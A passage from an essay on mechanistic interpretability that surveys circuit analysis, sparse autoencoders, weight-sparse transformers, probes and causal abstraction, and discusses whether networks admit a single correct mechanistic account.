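The classic example for language models is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The algorithm has three steps: find the names, identify the one that occurs twice, and copy the other, "Mary". The circuit that does this has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some are backups that take over when researchers ablate the main heads, and some make the right answer less likely.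 The three steps are enough to explain why the model says "Mary", but predictions based on them about the effect of ablating a head would often be wrong.

In 2023 DeepMind researchers tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to learn how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the work took months. The researchers found components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. They were able to give a short account of one task despite the model's size, but it was less complete than it had seemed.

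Arithmetic is a clearer example of something a network learns that may be hard to state briefly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that general-purpose language models add and subtract using many units that each apply a simple rule of thumb, rather than the method taught in schools or anything as tidy as the Clock. In a made-up example for 47 + 36, one unit favours answers between 70 and 90, another answers that end in 3, and a third answers above 80. Only 83 satisfies all three. Each rule is easy to state, but a model needs a great many of them to cover every sum.

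"It adds" is still a short and accurate description of such a model as long as its answers are right. The model makes mistakes when the rules of thumb don't quite narrow the answers down to one, and predicting those mistakes requires the long list. A short description of the behaviour therefore does not imply a short description of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on only modular addition, while a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else, which may partly explain why the first result is tidy.

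### How sparse autoencoders shorten a description

All of these circuits took people a long time to find, and the components were often hard to label because single units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers began using sparse autoencoders to get round this. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations of one layer, x, and computes a strength for every feature on a long list. It then tries to rebuild the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

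strengths: f = ReLU(Wx + b)

copy of x: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

W, b, c and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on are numbers that training adjusts to make the following quantity small:

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The second term makes most of the strengths zero. In the layer with two units and three features from the previous section, the directions were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.74) equal twice the second direction, but they also equal three times the second direction plus the other two. Both sums give the same copy, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty is smaller when only the second feature is used. Researchers choose λ, and a larger value leaves fewer active features and a worse copy. Some newer versions fix the number of active features directly.

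After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They can then describe a layer's activity on a particular word with a short list of labels instead of hundreds of numbers.

A rough count shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a layer has 768 units, and recording each activation takes 8 bits, or 6,144 bits per word of text. An autoencoder with 16,384 features describes the same activity with 30 of them. Naming a feature takes 14 bits and its strength 8, which makes 660 bits per word, not counting corrections. The list of directions costs about 100 million bits, but the saving pays for it after some 18,000 words. (These settings are made up, though not unusual.)

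The saving is smaller for a human reader, who has to know what 16,384 labels mean and can't assume they are all accurate. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features. So a sparse autoencoder can allow a brief description of what is happening in a layer at one moment, but not of what the layer can do.

The curve detectors show how the list can be longer than necessary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve features that the study of single units had missed, which made the account more complete but also longer. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studied the same network with a tool that finds blocks of several directions instead of single directions. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and a position on a circle within the block gave the curve's angle. The seemingly separate detectors, both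 the single units and the autoencoder's features, were pieces of this one variable.

The shorter description also covers an apparent exception. Some families of curve units don't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned by 180 degrees. *Structuring Sparsity* traces this to a second pattern in the block, which completes two cycles in a full turn and so gives any unit that reads it the same input for angles 180 degrees apart. Researchers had made an account of a network both shorter and more accurate, five years after the few English sentences.

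### A graph for each prompt

To explain an output, researchers also have to connect the features in different layers. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its language models. The method replaces part of the model's processing with features of a related kind, then calculates how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next word. Once researchers remove weak connections and group similar features, the graph may be readable. Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases were simplified, and each graph covered only one prompt.

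*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes why further progress is hard. The graphs don't fully explain why attention heads draw on the words they do. Connections that hold across all prompts are noisy, so researchers have to repeat the analysis for each prompt to get a clean result. Another method, which connects the features of sparse autoencoders into circuits, needs thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. These circuits are much smaller than the model but still too large to state briefly.

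### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues tried to make the network itself simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so they expected the circuits to be smaller.

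They tested this on 20 simple tasks that each required the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it, and fixed everything else at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

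One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The pruned circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each symbol. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find where the quotation began and copies the second number to the current position. The model writes a double mark if the copied number is positive and a single mark if it is negative. This short account covers everything the pruned circuit does.

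Other tasks had more complicated circuits. A circuit that counts brackets has 283 connections to the rest of its network, and Gao and colleagues left out further components with another 1,217. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

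Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. Instead they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the ordinary model contains something like the small circuit, though Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

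*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. Most of the weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation, but in a large model, a sentence about each of the others would still fill a library. Explaining every weight therefore doesn't provide a brief explanation of the whole network, and may not help people find one.

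### Whether short accounts predict anything new

Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a counterexample to Hendrycks and Hiscott's fear that short explanations always lose the rare cases, which would make them least reliable for unusual inputs. The model has to decide whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

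An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Here is a made-up version with a threshold of 0.07:

| Text | Opening brackets | Symbols | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | 1 (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket in a comment | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 2 (wrong) |

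Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, and the full model made both. It closed long nested lists with one bracket, and it closed a flat list with two when an earlier comment contained unmatched brackets. Models of similar ability that were not trained to be sparse also made the mistake with long nested lists.

The short account covered the rare failures here because they came from the same mechanism as the usual successes. "It closes brackets correctly" is just as short, but it describes only the behaviour and would have missed them. A short description of a mechanism can therefore predict failures that a short description of the behaviour leaves out. Compression still loses rare cases that the network handles separately, such as the 8 unrelated mistakes in the modular addition example.

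Gao and colleagues did not compare their predictions with what ordinary testing would have found. Testing the model on lists of different lengths would soon have revealed the first problem. The second would have been harder to guess, but trying thousands of odd inputs might have revealed it. The researchers did at least learn from the circuit which inputs to try.

A competing method that requires fewer resources is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Training uses labelled examples to find the weighted sum of activations that best separates them. In a comparison published in March 2025, Google DeepMind used probes as the baseline for detecting harmful intent in what users wrote, including kinds of text that the detector had not seen in training. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse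 than the probes, and that DeepMind afterwards gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

A probe has an advantage in this comparison because it can use everything in the activations and is trained on the question at hand. A sparse autoencoder has to describe all kinds of text with one list of features, and its copy of the activations is imperfect. If harmful intent isn't on the list, or the copy lacks the part of the activations that indicates it, no choice of features will fully make up for that. The comparison counts against the hope that a general vocabulary of features would predict behaviour better than a tool made for the purpose, but given the probe's advantages, it doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

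Later studies disagree about whether sparse autoencoders do better than probes, and the results depend heavily on how the two are compared. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, sparse autoencoders seemed to do better when the researchers combined features from all the words in a text, but most of the probes had used only the last word. The apparent advantage shrank when the researchers added a probe that could draw on every word. Gallifant and colleagues reported good classification results with sparse autoencoders, but their neural baseline also used only the last word. The survey cautions against attributing the disagreement to this difference alone, because the studies also used different models, features and classifiers. On present evidence, someone who has labelled examples of what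 they want to detect should probably start with a probe.

Probes can't replace mechanisms entirely, because they need those examples. Someone would have to suspect that stray brackets in comments cause trouble before training a probe to detect them. Detecting trouble with a probe also doesn't explain it, because the network may not use the information the probe detects.

Short labels can also fail when the inputs change. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one of its units. When they used a different collection of text, the unit responded most to other kinds of sentence. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits for this problem and found that some nodes kept a single meaning across all the code the model had trained on, while others had it only within the task. A label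 is therefore incomplete without the range of inputs on which it was tested.

### One behaviour and a whole network

Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison of a terabyte with a paragraph concerns the whole model, while every successful short account so far concerns one behaviour, so the two are compatible. Similarly, no one-paragraph summary could replace an encyclopedia, but people can read its individual articles. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that if a paragraph explained everything a model does, a much smaller model could do all of it. A much smaller model can indeed reproduce a single behaviour, since 12 nodes are enough to close a quotation.

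Kästner and Crook reply to the argument from size in a similar way. They agree that nobody could go through the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one by one. But they think nobody needs to, because researchers can look for patterns that involve many parameters at once, and a fairly abstract description is often enough. This is a good reply for someone who is worried about a particular behaviour, can ask for an account of it on a stated range of inputs, and knows how much error is acceptable.

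The case is weaker for someone who wants to be sure that a model will never do anything dangerous, because a collection of short accounts doesn't show which behaviours are missing from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for a complete mechanistic understanding as an "ambitious" research programme, separate from work that aims at particular safety tasks. The short accounts of quotation marks, names and curves are evidence that work on particular tasks can succeed, but much weaker evidence that the ambitious programme can, because researchers often picked those behaviours for being simple.

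Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Researchers could in principle test this using total description length. They would combine all their short accounts of one model, use them to predict its outputs on a large and varied sample of text, and count the corrections needed. If each new account removed many corrections, the model would appear to be regular. If the number of corrections hardly fell however many accounts they added, most of what the model had learned would be like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, which people can look up but not summarise.

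## Whether there is one correct account of the parts

Two research teams could each write a short account of how the same network does a task, and both accounts could predict its outputs despite describing different parts. Pluralists can welcome this if the accounts address different questions, but it is more awkward if they address the same question about the same inputs. The Clock and Pizza algorithms didn't raise this problem because different networks learned them. But if two incompatible accounts fit a single network equally well, it is unclear in what sense either describes its mechanism.

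How often this happens depends on what it takes for an account to fit. The theory of causal abstraction defines this precisely, by comparing the effects of interventions on a network with the effects of matching interventions on a simple model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory partly as protection against just-so stories, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with the network's internal workings.

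### Swapping a value between inputs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, usually by holding a variable at a fixed value.

Let L be the network and H the simple model. Comparing them takes two maps. The first, τ, turns the network's activations into values for H's variables. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on H. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

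τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then running the simple model, H. In the simplest version, each variable of H has its own group of units, and no unit belongs to two groups.

One proposed account of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. S is 9 on the input (4,5,6) and 3 on (1,2,3), where the answer is 6. If the account is correct, inserting S from the first input while the network processes the second should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If one hidden unit carries a + b and another carries c, patching the first unit with its activation from (4,5,6) does give 12.

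One successful swap proves little. Suppose the network's hidden units carry a and b + c instead, and researchers mistake the second of these for S. The same swap inserts 11, and the output is 1 + 11 = 12 again. Each number in (4,5,6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1,2,3), so replacing any two of them adds 6. Other swaps expose the mistake:

| Network processes | S comes from | Prediction | Output if the unit carries a + b | Output if the unit carries b + c |
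|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | (4,5,6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1,2,3) | (7,0,2) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| (2,2,2) | (1,5,4) | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| (0,4,1) | (3,3,3) | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. It is 100 percent for the first unit and 25 percent for the second. Researchers usually calculate it on a random sample of inputs, because trying every pair would take too long.

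A network can also carry S without a unit dedicated to it. Suppose the two hidden units are h1 = 2(a + b) − c and h2 = 2c − (a + b), and the output is h1 + h2. The units are at 3 and 3 on (1,2,3), and at 12 and 3 on (4,5,6). Patching the first unit from the second input into the first gives 15, and patching the second unit gives 6. Neither gives 12, the output expected when only a + b changes. But (2h1 + h2)/3 always equals a + b, and (h1 + 2h2)/3 always equals c. Researchers can convert the activations into these coordinates, change the first from 3 to 9, leave the second at 3, and convert back. The units are then at 15 and −3, and the output is 12.

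Geiger and colleagues call such a reversible change of coordinates a translation. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some permitted translation. They give the example of a network that learned to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The candidate algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. In a 2024 study, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of individual units, but they succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. A program can find such a rotation by starting with any rotation and adjusting it until as many swaps as possible produce the right output, then scoring it on swaps it has not used.

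### Counting the accounts that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether tests like these pick out a single account. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate accounts. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each, and they searched it in two ways.

The first search began with circuits. Méloux and colleagues removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers by themselves. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output agreed with the unit's activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. The second search began with algorithms. They took two ways of building exclusive-or from simpler gates and looked for groups of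 units that matched the intermediate steps under every swap. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Combining the exclusive-or networks A and B shows how two circuits in one network can each pass as complete. The combined network has all four of their hidden units, and its output is the average of A's and B's answers, with anything above 0.25 counted as a 1. It is right on all four inputs. Without B's units, the output for (0,1) falls from 1 to 0.5, which still counts as a 1, so A's half passes as a complete circuit, and B's half does too. The network actually uses both methods, counting the inputs and cancelling the excess in one half and taking differences in the other.

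The problem in this example arises partly because the test is too lenient. It checks whether a circuit can do the task alone, but not whether the omitted parts also contributed. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every omission, which would rule out both halves here. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because they see no good reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

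Méloux and colleagues found that more accounts fitted larger networks. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

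Exclusive-or has only four basic inputs, so even with the slightly noisy versions the networks also saw, there is little evidence to tell one account from another. When Méloux and colleagues made networks compute several logic gates at once, up to four, the number of accounts fell significantly. A language model has to do far more with its units than compute four gates, so fewer accounts might fit any one of its behaviours. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

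### Maps that do the network's work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that does the task, provided that four other conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
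2. Different inputs always produce different activations in each layer.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.

The second and third conditions suggest how such a translation could work. Since each input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, the map can act as a lookup table that assigns each pattern the value the algorithm's variable should have. A swap may create a combination of values that no input produces, but the map can send that combination to a pattern that the later layers turn into the predicted output.

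The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used three kinds of map: one that left the units as they were, one that rotated the coordinates, and one that was itself a reversible neural network. They first tested these maps on a small three-layer network that did the task of judging two pairs. Under rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, which might suggest that the separate comparisons were over by then. Under the reversible networks, the most flexible maps, the algorithm fitted every layer nearly perfectly, so the results no longer supported that conclusion.

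More surprisingly, flexible maps scored over 80 percent on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues got similar results with language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small. The algorithm they tested has one middle variable, which records which of the two people is doing the giving, so swapping its value should change the answer to the other name. The algorithm could be aligned even with the two smallest models, which never learned the task, and the scores were nearly perfect for untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to networks that do the task.

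The maps had probably learned to do the task themselves. A flexible map has many adjustable numbers of its own, and training sets them using the correct answers. The network only needs to preserve enough information about the input for the map to use, which an untrained network can do. Researchers faced the same difficulty with probes. If a powerful probe can read a property from a network's activations, either the network or the probe may have computed it. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how complicated the probe is, but never settled on one.

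Even the flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm in practice. One proposed algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object and does all the comparing in a final step. Its scores stayed near 50 percent, which is chance on a yes-or-no task, with every map Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect that their maps were not powerful enough, since the first object still seemed recoverable from the activations. So a map may exist in principle even if no one can find it.

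### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had already met this problem in asking when a physical object carries out a computation. According to Geiger and colleagues, Hilary Putnam gave an early answer in 1967, that it must be possible to map the object's states to the computation's states so that each change in the object matches a step in the computation. In 1988, Putnam argued that his own requirement is so weak that it makes claims about computation trivial.

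Suppose a machine passes through states 1, 2, 1 and 3, and a rock in the sun warms from 10.0 degrees to 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. If we label 10.0 and 10.2 as state 1, 10.1 as state 2 and 10.3 as state 3, the rock goes through the same sequence. We could choose other labels to match a different machine, so we learn nothing about the rock from the match.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a real implementation needs more than a matching sequence. The computation's state has several components, and each must correspond to its own part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. If the machine would have gone to state 3 after a different input, the rock must have a matching disposition, and labelling the rock's states does not give it one.

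Causal abstraction lets researchers test Chalmers's requirement by experiment, because each swap tests what would have happened if one component had been different. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Putnam's labels on the rock fit only what did happen, whereas Sutter and colleagues' maps also match the results of the swaps.

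Chalmers could object that the coordinates these maps produce are not parts of the network. That seems right for a map that works like a lookup table. But a rotated coordinate isn't a physical part in the ordinary sense either, and without such coordinates researchers would have missed the algorithm in the network that judges pairs. Anyone who makes this objection has to explain why some maps reveal parts of the network while others invent them.

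### Features that split and combine

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders don't propose an algorithm first, but they face the same question about their lists of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the one correct list would have to be unique and complete, and its features would have to be atomic, meaning that none of them breaks down into others.

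Feature splitting is one reason to doubt that there is one correct account of the parts. Where a small autoencoder learns one broad feature, a larger one often learns several narrower ones. For example, a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had separate features for the letters, the digits and base64 that encoded ordinary text. Splitting by itself is not a problem, because both sets of features could be correct at different levels of detail, just as a list of animals can say "dog" or name the breeds.

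Leask and colleagues found two more serious problems. They compared autoencoders of different sizes, mostly trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. If a new feature made its copy of the activations more accurate, the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. If the feature made the copy less accurate, the smaller autoencoder had already represented that information, and the combined version included it twice. Features without a close match in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the copy. In one comparison, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features had no close match among the smaller one's 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder therefore lacked some of the information in the larger one, rather than representing all of it more coarsely.

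The other problem is that larger autoencoders can combine features instead of dividing them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but describing a blue square then takes two of them. A larger autoencoder may learn nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs only one. This lowers the training penalty. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has length 1, using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points halfway between them gives the same activations at a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41.

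To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned for its 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction with an average of four components from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. They then gave a language model descriptions of a feature's components and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns leave out a lot.

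Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of autoencoder gives the one correct list, and advise researchers to try several sizes for the task at hand. They leave open whether another method could find such a list. In the colour example, the penalty favours using few features at once, whether or not the network processes colour and shape separately. A better test of whether it does is to replace only the colour in the activations for a blue square with the colour from a red circle. If the network then behaves as if it had seen a red square, it has a separate variable for colour. If no such replacement works, there is less reason to prefer the list of six.

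### Justifying a restriction on the maps

A level of description can be useful without being real in any interesting sense. Lines of latitude help sailors navigate, but they aren't physical features of the sea. To show that a network really has a level between its architecture and its performance, we need facts about the network that don't depend on which account we prefer. Some replies to the triviality argument provide such facts, while others show only that a particular account is convenient.

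The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem doesn't apply to these. To show anything about the network, the restriction needs a justification beyond tidy results, and the way networks compute provides one. A unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can extract in a single step any variable that is itself a weighted sum of those activations. Later layers would probably be unable to use a variable that only a lookup table could extract. If this argument is right, an account that satisfies the restriction has some claim to describe the network itself.

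The training runs of the language models give this some support. In the largest model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability to complete the sentences, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100 percent throughout. Sutter and colleagues were drawn to the linear maps for this reason, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the computation itself.

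Linear maps can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol in the direction of a pattern and its position in the sequence in the pattern's size. A linear map can't separate the symbol from its position. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stored non-linearly, although other researchers had found features in such models that needed more than one dimension.

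A linear map also doesn't always identify a step that the network takes. Suppose a network adds a, b and c with two hidden units, h1 = a + b + c and h2 = a + b − c, but its output is just h1. Half the sum of the units is a + b, and half their difference is c. If researchers replace the value of a + b for the input (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 5, 6), the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. This matches an account in which the network first adds a and b, then adds c, and every other swap will match it too. But the network computes the total directly in h1, and nothing later uses h2. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit like this. They are willing to say that it implements the account, because the account gives perfect control over the output, but they doubt that such an account explains much.

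Restricting the maps would not have helped Méloux and colleagues either, because they already matched algorithms only to groups of whole units, without mixing coordinates. Gauderis and colleagues use a more general rule, which is to prefer the simplest explanation within a given error. If the length of the map counts as part of the explanation, this rule heavily penalises lookup tables, which need an entry for every input, while a rotation of 16 coordinates takes only 120 numbers to specify. But what counts as concise depends partly on the reader. Conciseness is a good reason to work with one account, but it is evidence about the network only if the shorter account also correctly predicts something new.

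### New inputs

The best way to distinguish what a network has learned from what a map has learned is to keep the map fixed and change the inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, and it scored low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to identify who was giving something to whom. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this, because the map scored well on them.

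This reply supports the view that a middle level is real. If researchers fix an account and its map in advance, and the account still predicts the results of swaps on new kinds of input, the regularity is unlikely to come from the map. Part of the network must treat the new inputs the same way as the old ones.

Geiger and colleagues also think new inputs matter because of what people want explanations for. Researchers cannot test every input and may train the network further, and most tasks have no exact boundaries. They give the example of a child who can judge pairs of shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, we would conclude that the account was too general. The same reasoning applies to networks. Geiger and colleagues report a 2025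 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how models would do on variations of a task. One task was to decide whether a price lay between two others, and a variation gave the prices in another currency. Roughly speaking, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

Testing on new inputs can rule out many accounts and still leave more than one. Hu and colleagues suggest making the tests more demanding by predicting more than the final output. Researchers would specify the operation a component performs, then work out which later activations should change after an intervention, when they should change, and which should stay the same. Two accounts that predict the same final output may differ in their predictions about these activations.

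### What stays the same when features vary

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders that started from different random weights. For each feature, they estimated how likely a similar one was to appear in another training run. Some features were stable. The unstable ones were concentrated in subspaces, which are smaller regions of the activation space, like a plane within a room. These subspaces reappeared from run to run.

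Suppose a network uses a plane in its activation space, and one autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). For the activations (3, 4), the first autoencoder gives strengths of 3 and 4, and the second gives 5 and 0. Both describe the same point. If the network's activations are spread evenly around the plane, both pairs do equally well on the training objective, so the starting weights determine which one an autoencoder learns. The effect of ablating one feature depends on which pair is used, but ablating the whole plane has the same effect in both descriptions.

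Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that a method can recover such a subspace even when it can't identify the individual features that produced the data. They also found that each unstable feature had little effect on its own. A researcher who reported one as a part of the mechanism would be reporting something that arose by chance in one training run. The subspace is a better candidate for something real, because it doesn't depend on the starting weights.

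Reproducibility isn't enough, because the autoencoders in such a comparison all have the same kind of objective and may share a bias, like the preference for combinations that Leask and colleagues describe. Researchers would still have to intervene on the subspace to find out whether the network uses it. If it does, there is a fact about the network at an intermediate level, though a coarser one than a list of separate features would provide.

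### Accepting several accounts

The remaining option is to stop looking for a single account. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and that they use whichever is easier for the problem. Similarly, someone who wants to predict or control a network might not mind having several accounts that work. Méloux and colleagues also recount a dispute in which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model.

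That reply defends an account's usefulness, but not the claim that it describes how the network normally works. There is a stronger case that accounts describe something real when several of them agree about every intervention, because what they agree on doesn't depend on which one is chosen. Suppose a network has three hidden units that carry a, b and c, and its output is their sum. If researchers group the first two units, every swap fits the account that the network first computes a + b. If they group the last two instead, every swap fits the account that it first computes b + c. Both accounts also predict the same output whenever anyone changes a single unit. They agree on a fact about the network, which is that its output depends on the three units only through their total. The order of the additions belongs only to the accounts. An engineer could use either account to predict the effect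 of an edit, even though no unit holds a + b.
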